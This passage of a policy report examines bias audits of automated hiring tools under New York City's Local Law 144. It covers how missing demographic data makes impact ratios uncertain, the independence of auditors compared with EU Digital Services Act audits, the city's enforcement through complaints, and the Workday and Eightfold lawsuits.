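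Dividing both ends of the range of possible selection rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. Another 60 applicants were of unknown sex. If all 60 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 160 = 0.28 and their ratio 0.56. If all 60 were women whom it selected, their rate would be 105 ÷ 160 = 0.66 and their ratio 1.31, and men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.76.

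The possible range is slightly wider than these limits because the method holds the men's rate at 0.5. For example, if 15 of the unknown applicants were men who advanced and 45 were women who did not, the women's ratio would be 0.55.

For small groups, the range of possible ratios can be so wide that the published ratio is nearly meaningless. In another sample audit in DCWP's rule, the tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.85, and the sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If race was unknown for all 250, the Native American ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

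Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example above, 30 of the 60 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.69 instead of 0.56. Under this assumption, the share of lower limits below 0.8 fell to 28%.

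The 70% is a fair measure of how often a published audit fails to rule out a ratio below 0.8, but a poor guide to how many ratios really are that low. The missing applicants cannot all be women for one calculation and all men for the next, so the worst cases cannot all be true together. The 28% avoids this problem and is the more reasonable figure for judging how fragile the results are. But its calculation still assumes that the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group, and it includes ratios that were already below 0.8. Like the 70%, it is not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

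Gerchick and colleagues preferred the 70% figure because it required fewer assumptions. They had also reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and thought it unlikely that people who withhold their race or sex resemble those who give it.

BABL AI's Eightfold audit may show that applicants who declared a race scored differently from those who did not. It covers 16.2 million applications with a declared sex but only 10.6 million with a declared race, so at least 5.6 million had the first and not the second. Every racial group has a scoring rate (the share of applications counted as above the median) of more than 0.6, yet at most half of a sample can score above its own median. The median may have come from a larger pool that included people who had not declared a race. If so, those who declared one scored better than those who did not. Alternatively, the calculation may have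 counted scores equal to the median, which would be common because Eightfold's scores go up in half-points. The published tables do not show which explanation is correct, and they omit applications with no declared sex or race without giving their number.

### What it means to pass

In its audit of Eightfold, BABL AI gave the company's testing and internal controls an overall "PASS". Another firm, TruEra, ran the tests, and BABL AI checked them against a list of criteria. One criterion required Eightfold to explain any ratio below 0.8, but none required ratios to reach 0.8. The report explicitly does not certify that the model is "bias-free", though an applicant who sees only the verdict could easily think it does.

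Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green on a dashboard. Before the rule was final, the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, had told DCWP that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate.

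### Proposed repairs and the auditors' view

Several of the ten recommendations from Gerchick and colleagues would make the figures easier to interpret. Auditors would report disparities across the whole range of scores, especially at the cut-offs employers actually use. They would explain whose data they pooled and how. They would also publish bounds that account for missing demographic data, and the selection rate for applicants who did not disclose their sex or race.

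That last figure would be easy to provide, since the employer already knows whom it selected. In the example with 60 unknown applicants, suppose 27 of them advanced. If all 60 were women, the women's selection rate would be 72 ÷ 160 = 0.45 and the ratio would stay at 0.9. The figure would not remove all doubt, because if the 27 were men and the other 33 were women, the ratio would be 0.56.

Other recommendations concern records. Employers would register an audit before using the tool and send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Old audits would stay online at their own addresses. Each file would be machine-readable and would identify the version of the tool, the date it was first used and the period the data covers. Most of this is ordinary filing and needs no agreement on how to measure bias, so a city could adopt it first. Choosing better measures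 is harder, and Gerchick and colleagues concede that even all ten changes would probably not make audits effective.

Auditors share some of these complaints. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) are from Eticas.ai, an audit firm that built software to automate compliance with the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they report difficulties with the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and impact ratios, and with the reliability of the data. DCI Consulting Group does not appear to have replied publicly to Gerchick and colleagues, but it wrote in its report for Pfizer that some of the city's requirements are "not aligned to contemporary adverse impact analysis practices". It followed them only because the law required it to.

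The city's DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found very few breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt's post on DCI's blog, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the State Comptroller's office found 17 potential violations, including problems with the quality of the audits and with their data or methods.

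## Independent auditors: access, standards and who pays

An auditor hired by the employer or the vendor makes most of the judgements behind a published impact ratio, such as which data to use and how to treat small groups. Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent but gives them no power to demand data, and the city doesn't require auditors to have any qualifications.

### One audit from contract to publication

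In the earlier example, a Manhattan firm leases software that rejects every applicant who scores below 60. The firm picks an auditor and agrees the fee and scope in a private contract. It may first pay a consultancy to get its records in order, a service known in the trade as a "pre-audit".

The auditor needs each applicant's score, sex and race. The vendor often holds the scores, but the city's law doesn't require it to give the auditor anything. A vendor that does help may offer restricted access to its database instead of the full records.

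In one example in DCWP's final rule, the employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers. The vendor therefore supplies the evidence, even though it could lose customers over a low ratio. Cen and Alur note that the city leaves the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

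The auditor delivers the results to the client. The rule does not require the auditor to send them to DCWP or to report a client that keeps using the tool without publishing. A client that publishes must keep the summary online until six months after it last uses the tool. The contract, the fee, the applicant records and the auditor's working papers can all stay private, as can any earlier results the client disliked.

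### The city's test of independence

DCWP's first draft defined an independent auditor only as someone "not involved in using or developing an AEDT", according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. An employer's own finance department might have passed that test. The final rule requires an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and it disqualifies an auditor who:

1. is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
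2. has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit; or
3. has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company at any point during the audit.

The second and third conditions apply only during the audit, so an auditor could sell its shares in the vendor the day before starting work. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise nobody could be paid for an audit. The rule does not address selling other services to the client. If a consultancy advises a vendor on raising its low ratios and then audits the same tool, it may count as having helped to develop the tool, but this is unclear under the rule. The rule also does not require accreditation, adherence to a professional standard or a periodic change of auditor.

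Groves and colleagues learned that some employers did early audits in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent. The second condition appears to forbid this, because the auditors were the employer's own staff. While DCWP was drafting the rule, one hiring platform asked it to accept an internal team instead of requiring an outside auditor.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024. They list six of the 17 as having carried out audits and written the reports. Others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Some did more than one of these jobs. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of problems auditors met, but not of how often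 they met them.

Getting data was persistently difficult. One interviewee said "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor" and that they had to be aggressive to get the records. Another's clients shared little data until the first results suggested a problem, then gave full access.

Some clients had no demographic data, and some argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect it. One auditor described a client that had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. If an auditor assumes an even split among both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio is 1 whatever the tool does. Other auditors guessed sex and race from applicants' names, although DCWP forbids this.

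The interviewees also read the rules differently. One said DCWP's guidance hardly covered how to sample data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". They disagreed about whether an auditor may also give advice. Two who sold pre-audit services thought an auditor should only grade a system, so they refused to call themselves auditors. Others saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit. That may well be true, but the auditor then ends up checking its own work. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two interviewees said they earned more from wider consultancy than from Local Law 144 audits, which a client buys once a year at most.

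One auditor compared clients' reactions to a bad result to the stages of grief, with clients first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that helped run the interviews, quotes someone with experience at a vendor in its policy paper *Code & conduct* (2024) on why clients withhold such results: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Other clients were waiting to see whether DCWP would fine anyone.

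Auditors have seen unpublished results. In interviews for *Null Compliance*, they indicated that many, if not most, AEDTs on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Auditors who also sell advice on reducing bias have some incentive to see the problem as widespread, but their account is consistent with the suspicion that employers withhold the worst audits.

The interviewees saw some value in the law. Several said it had given clients a reason to document their systems and improve how they handled data, and one called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that was bound to come out badly.

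### A stronger design in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives auditors much of what New York left out. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and publishes the list, so none can quietly exempt itself. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

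Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the service complies, a phrase that Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) highlight in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. In accounting, it means high but not absolute confidence. Article 37(4), reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

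| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies | The employer | The Commission |
| Who hires and pays the auditor | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
| What the auditor can demand | Nothing | All relevant data, access to premises and answers to questions |
| Other work for the client | No explicit limit | No consultancy on the audited matters for 12 months before or after |
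| What the auditor delivers | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | A conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report and the platform's response, without confidential parts |

Article 37 also forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and bars any firm from auditing the same service for more than ten consecutive years. The platform still chooses its auditor, as an employer does in New York.

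### What the first rounds found

The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The auditors assessed them against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that 18 of the 19 services received negative opinions, though its figure includes "qualified" opinions, which accountants use when a company has complied except in certain respects. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), Wikipedia was the only service that did not receive a negative opinion, and 19 of the 23 services in the second round, in 2025, received negative opinions.

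Auditors paid by the platforms had therefore told nearly all of them that they were breaking the law. Many of the failures concerned fairly concrete duties. KPMG compared negative results across services and found that recurring subjects included terms and conditions and users' tools for reporting illegal content.

Auditors were much gentler on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to such things as fundamental rights, public health and civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found mostly positive conclusions on these articles, some with comments. Only the auditor of X, formerly Twitter, reached any negative conclusions. The auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure.

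One duty under Article 34 shows how auditors avoided harder judgements. A platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They would have had to decide what counts as critical to find that a platform had wrongly skipped an assessment. By contrast, auditors consistently gave positive conclusions on the Article 34 duty to keep the documents behind risk assessments, except at X, where the auditor could not verify that the documents existed.

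Several researchers thought the audit reports fell short. The University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticised auditors for leaving gaps and seeming reluctant to interpret the law, especially on the recommendation systems that choose what users see. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency duties, which should be easier to check than systemic risk. Albert, who also belongs to the DSA Observatory, adds that the reports are vague about methods and evidence, so outsiders have trouble judging their conclusions.

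Other assessments were kinder. A Commission official told Bertuzzi (2024) that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting their faults. Tech Policy Press, a news and analysis site, called the first round of audits the most comprehensive and independent account yet of how these platforms operate. Both can be right without contradicting the critics on systemic risk. New York's audits are far less detailed than these.

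Platforms published their third round of Digital Services Act risk reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their outlet has built a searchable library where people can ask an AI assistant about the reports and trace its answers to a page.

### When the Commission is already investigating

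In the first round, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on some or all of the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. The Commission was already investigating all four services, and the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors not to reach a conclusion in many such cases, saying the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. He cites Daniel Holznagel's argument that the legal basis for these disclaimers is doubtful, and notes that the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

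FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did not follow that advice. Although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, FTI concluded that X had breached parts of Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but it could not produce the document. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard and not assessing the risks that leaving the posts up could create.

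X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might eventually disagree with them. For the second round it hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the change of auditor replaced a negative conclusion with none. The Act permits such a change, and X may have had other reasons for it.

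The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but it had still not decided whether X had broken the systemic-risk rules, on which FTI had given its answer a year earlier. Across the industry, auditors gave 18 services negative opinions in 2024, yet the fine on X was the Commission's first decision that any company had failed to comply with the Act. The Commission did not necessarily think the auditors were wrong, since it has to make its own legal findings and platforms may have fixed some of the faults. Disclaimers also keep open contradictions rare, because when an auditor gives no opinion, the Commission has none to contradict. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. TikTok can still contest that finding.

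### Does payment decide the result?

Critics of paid auditing argue that an auditor who wants to be hired again will avoid upsetting the client. *Null Compliance* cites studies of air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. Albert asks whether "audit capture" has already happened under the DSA, which is a reasonable question given the case of X.

The wider European record supports the charge less. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Sixteen others kept an auditor that had just given them a negative opinion. Perhaps those opinions did the platforms little harm, because the faults were minor or cheap to fix. But the same firms were strict with their clients about tools for reporting illegal content and lenient about systemic risk. Fees cannot explain that difference, since they came from the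 same clients. The lack of any agreed measure of systemic risk explains it better. X was also paying FTI when FTI wrote the most critical report of the round, although as the customer X was free to choose another auditor for the next one.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that companies pay their financial auditors too, and that investors still rely on the accounts. Finance manages the conflict with licences that an auditor can lose, liability for bad work and a public body that inspects audit firms. Even so, in November 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. The fine supports both sides, because a licensed firm cheated but a regulator with the power to inspect its work caught it. DCWP has no comparable authority over the auditors in New York. The DSA requires expertise and professional ethics of its auditors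 but sets up no body to license them, although most of the first audits came from accountancy firms already supervised in their main business.

Liability can also make auditors less useful. If Albert is right about the disclaimers, the auditors kept quiet because they had something to lose. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to compare accounts with, and Articles 34 and 35 have no equivalent. Without such standards, even a licensed auditor would have to choose between making a personal judgement and checking the paperwork.

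New York's problems would be easier to fix by accrediting auditors, because the city already prescribes the calculation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) raised accreditation before the city's law took effect. Groves and colleagues propose an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for algorithm auditors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants accredited auditors listed on a public register like the one for England's chartered accountants. Under such a scheme, an auditor who assumed an even split of men and women could lose the right to practise. Accreditation alone would not make vendors hand over their records, so the law would also need a right of access like the one in Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

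Licensing could also shrink the market. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 European audits, and the Commission official who praised the auditors' diligence said the Commission was watching for problematic market dynamics. The large consultancies were not doing Local Law 144 audits when Groves and colleagues ran their interviews, so smaller specialists would bear most of the cost of an expensive licence.

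The European Commission could address the problem that X exposed without changing who pays the auditors. It could state that an open investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion, or require a new auditor to respond to each of its predecessor's findings. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* has invited evidence for an evaluation of the whole Act. Critics of the audits can use their submissions to press for both changes.

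## How breaches come to light: complaints, inspections and lawsuits

Bias auditors in New York report to the clients who pay them, not to DCWP, which has mostly relied on complaints to learn of breaches. Local Law 144 also lets DCWP investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that it rarely did so.

### Why so few applicants complain

Applicants will not think to complain to DCWP unless they suspect that software scored them, so an employer that never sends the required notice leaves them with no reason to complain. Unlike an underpaid worker, who can check a payslip, a rejected applicant has only a short email, which may read the same whether a recruiter or a program made the decision.

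Some applicants guess from the speed of a rejection that an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) was used. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that plaintiffs suing the software company Workday point to rejections that arrived within hours of their applications. But a quick rejection is weak evidence of an AEDT, because the employer may have applied a fixed rule, such as turning away anyone without a work permit, and Local Law 144 probably doesn't cover such rules.

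Suppose an employer illegally scores 1,000 applicants without telling them. If 5% of them suspect it, 10% of those complain, and 25% of the complaints reach the right office, DCWP hears from about one person (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.25). The first two rates are invented, but the third comes from test calls by state auditors.

Complaints are also most likely against employers that partly comply. If a company sends notices but posts no audit, an applicant can spot the gap, but if it does neither, the applicant has no sign of a breach. One would therefore expect few complaints whether employers were obeying the law or ignoring it. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covers hiring software, reports that DCWP had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

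### A complaint's route through 311

The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audits public agencies. Its staff examined DCWP's enforcement of the hiring law from July 2023, when enforcement began, to June 2025, and published their findings in December 2025. They interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints.

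The fullest accounts of the audit come from DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, and from Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting. DCI sells bias audits under this law and carried out the HireVue audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. Both firms stand to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement, though they describe the findings consistently.

Applicants who wanted to complain online about AEDTs found no explicit instructions for doing so. Calling 311 probably wouldn't have helped either, since 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to submit the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

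*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, reports that three of 12 test calls were routed correctly. With so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even a 43% failure rate would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

The city did not log most of the test calls as AEDT complaints, so DCWP could not have known how many complaints it was missing. Its complaint records also often left out what the complaint was about or how the case ended. Timko and Schmidt add that many complaints went unresolved or got an inadequate review, and that DCWP did not check whether employers had fixed the problems it found.

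According to the same blog post, DCWP received only two complaints about the law in two years. If three-quarters of genuine complaints also failed to reach the department, people tried to complain about eight times, which is still very few for a city of New York's size. Better call handling would help, but most of the missing complaints were probably never made. DCWP had not looked into why there were so few, and had done little to tell the public about the law.

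### The review of 32 companies

DCWP did check some employers without waiting for complaints. It reviewed 32 companies whose published audits appeared in work by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning auditors' independence and how employers posted the results.

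DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal procedure, the "Enforcement Workbook", or consulted the technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The state auditors presumed that the department had skipped these steps in other cases too.

The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. No tribunal has ruled on them, and some may concern matters the city leaves to the bias auditor, such as how much historical data is enough. But counts of one and 17 from the same companies suggest that DCWP had no consistent method for reading an audit.

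All 32 companies in this review had published something, so it could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The state auditors suggested where to look for such employers. They searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, for the names of companies that sold or used hiring tools. DCWP did not routinely follow such leads.

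### What DCWP accepted and refused

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, of which DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff in different divisions to handle them, and track each one from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the city's technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews, software demonstrations and reviews of system documents in its investigations.

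Demonstrations and interviews could help an inspector judge how much weight recruiters give a score. But recruiters may behave differently when an inspector is watching, so New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would still need the system's logs.

DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found, though it said it might review some of them. The recommendation to investigate these may be the one it accepted in part, since it refused only two of the 13 outright.

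These choices put more pressure on employers that have already published an audit. DCWP can track when an audit it knows about is due for renewal, but without a process for finding the others, it has no such date for a company that never posted one. An employer that published in 2023 and then let its audit lapse would therefore be easier to catch than one that never followed the law.

DCWP said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department enforces many laws besides this one. According to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial site that summarises public hearings, it had about 40 enforcement attorneys in early 2026 and carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year. A department that size cannot investigate every New York employer's hiring practices, but it could have checked 32 published audits against a list of requirements.

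### A more aggressive regulator

DCWP gave those answers before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026. Levine had run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection under President Biden. The law firm WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and decide who will respond if DCWP contacts them.

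The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a speech in which Levine said the city's approach to AI is to enforce existing laws and strengthen its ability to challenge technology companies. He also appeared at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October 2026. The Council is considering several new AI bills.

The department also has a new research division. It helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The division's announced task is wage and hour enforcement, but DCWP's work on sick leave suggests how the department might enforce the hiring law. Half of employees with access to paid sick leave use at least one day a year, according to a September 2026 summary by the NYC Central Labor Council, a federation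 of unions. DCWP now treats unusually low use in an employer's records as a strong sign of a breach, so no worker has to complain first.

Hiring software has no such benchmark, because nobody knows what share of employers should have an audit. DCWP could start with the vendors, which may know which customers have turned on a scoring feature. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but the firm describes this power in connection with consumer protection cases, and an out-of-state vendor might fight a subpoena. If DCWP obtained a list of New York customers, it could ask each one without a published audit how it uses the scores.

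A bill introduced in November 2026, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, would let DCWP act faster against businesses that take unfair advantage of consumers. It might not help job applicants, because they are not buying anything from the employer.

As of early December 2026, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to be public. DCWP may have settled cases quietly or have investigations under way. Levine could reverse the earlier refusals without waiting for legislation, since the law already allows DCWP to look for breaches itself.

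### Suing the vendor

A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can demand documents and written answers from the other side before trial, a process called discovery. Local Law 144 gives neither applicants nor bias auditors that power. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, is the most important test of what discovery can reveal about hiring software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate. His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and show that it caused the disparity.

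Workday sells software and does not hire for its customers, so it argued that it was the wrong defendant. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. According to the complaint, employers had delegated part of the hiring process, including rejections, to Workday's tools. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts no duties on vendors. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, notes that the court's ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose itself.

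Judge Lin then let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can join a single case. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since September 2020. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that they had all faced the same policy. The judge found that the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was such a policy.

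Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways. The judge replied that the question of disparate impact was common to all the applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. Under New York's rule, whether an employer has any duties depends on that weight. Bias audits under Local Law 144 would not have resolved Mobley's age claim, since they compare applicants only by sex and race or ethnicity.

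Certification also helped with the problem that applicants do not know what happened to them. The court authorised a notice about the case, and people who might have been affected had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms. More than 15,000 joined. DCWP's complaint system had reportedly drawn two people in two years, though the comparison is loose because the lawsuit covers the whole country and offers a chance of compensation.

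### What discovery produced

Workday provided some of the evidence early, explaining in written answers that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can turn the feature on or off.

The plaintiffs had less success with the data they needed to measure bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a ruling of 29 May 2026 on several disputes about evidence. The main results so far are:

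| Evidence | Outcome for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|
| How Workday's matching feature works | Workday explained it in written answers |
| Workday's internal bias tests | Refused, because of attorney-client privilege |
| Applicant records of Workday's customers | Refused; plaintiffs must ask the employers |
| Reports to federal agencies on Workday's own workforce | Ordered, because Workday uses the same tools itself |

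The court let Workday withhold its bias test results as privileged because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was to obtain legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday told customers in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Under this ruling, a vendor can advertise that it tests its software and still keep the results from people who say the software harmed them.

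Audits under Local Law 144 may be harder to shield from disclosure, since employers commission them to comply with a regulation. Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to a summary by the news site PYMNTS of an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. If courts keep distinguishing compliance audits from tests done through lawyers, a company has a reason to run its most thorough tests through its lawyers and keep the public audit narrow. DLA Piper already suggests that New York employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing audits.

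The applicant records were out of reach because Workday's contracts state that each customer owns its data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that employers may have to hand over the same records under a subpoena. But some employers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to work out the problem.

CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep the data that would reveal adverse impact, a plaintiff or agency in a discrimination case may be able to infer it. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, missing records mostly protect the employer, because an outsider cannot show that the law applied.

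### Workday's case against the collective

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and refuse the plaintiffs' September request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. It also says recruiters at each employer made the decisions, so a court would have to examine those decisions job by job.

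The plaintiffs' statistical expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are serious gaps in an age discrimination case, but they result partly from the plaintiffs' failure to get the employers' records, and they do not show that the software treated older applicants fairly.

Workday compared employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants described rejection or silence from both groups of employers. This comparison cannot detect a moderate bias, since most applications fail anyway. If a feature advanced 3% of younger applicants and 2% of older ones, the impact ratio for older applicants would be 0.67, well below four-fifths, but 97% of the younger applicants and 98% of the older ones would still be rejected.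 The people who joined the case are also likely to be those who had the least success.

The 112 employers are better evidence of how many companies use such software. They make up fewer than one in five of the employers in Workday's comparison. If New York employers are similar, many that lack a published audit may not have switched on a scoring feature, which would support DCWP's view that breaches are not widespread. The figure is only a rough guide, because it covers one vendor's features, comes from a party to the case, and includes only employers to which these plaintiffs happened to apply. Still, Wright and colleagues could not find out which employers used covered tools, and the lawsuit provided at least a partial answer for about 600.

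A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people could still sue individually, but few could afford the experts needed to prove bias in a large company's software.

### The suit against Eightfold

Applicants brought a different kind of case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in California in January 2026. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), they allege that Eightfold's hiring software profiled and scored them without adequate disclosure. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. The act lets people see what such a company holds about them and dispute mistakes. It also requires employers to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

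The case against Eightfold depends on whether a hiring score counts as a consumer report. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) contrasts this question with the discrimination claims in *Mobley*. Both sides have reasonable arguments. Eightfold assesses individuals and supplies the scores to employers for use in hiring, much as a background check company does. But if its software only processes applications that employers already hold, Eightfold looks more like a supplier of office software than a credit bureau.

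The plaintiffs do not need to prove that Eightfold's scores favour any group, so they can avoid much of the statistical evidence that has delayed *Mobley*. They have to show what the company produced about them and what it told them. A rejected applicant could not use BABL AI's published audit of Eightfold to find their own score or correct an error in their profile. If the plaintiffs win, applicants across the country could gain the ability to do both, and the vendor could be partly responsible for providing it. A win would not stop a tool from discriminating, and applicants would still see only their own files.

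### Federal retreat and the cost of private suits

Federal agencies can bring discrimination cases themselves, so that applicants don't have to pay for lawyers and experts. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, gives an example from 2021. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) won relief for women whom a company had rejected as truck drivers because of a test it could not show was related to the work. Some of the women had already done the job successfully. Burrows chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025.

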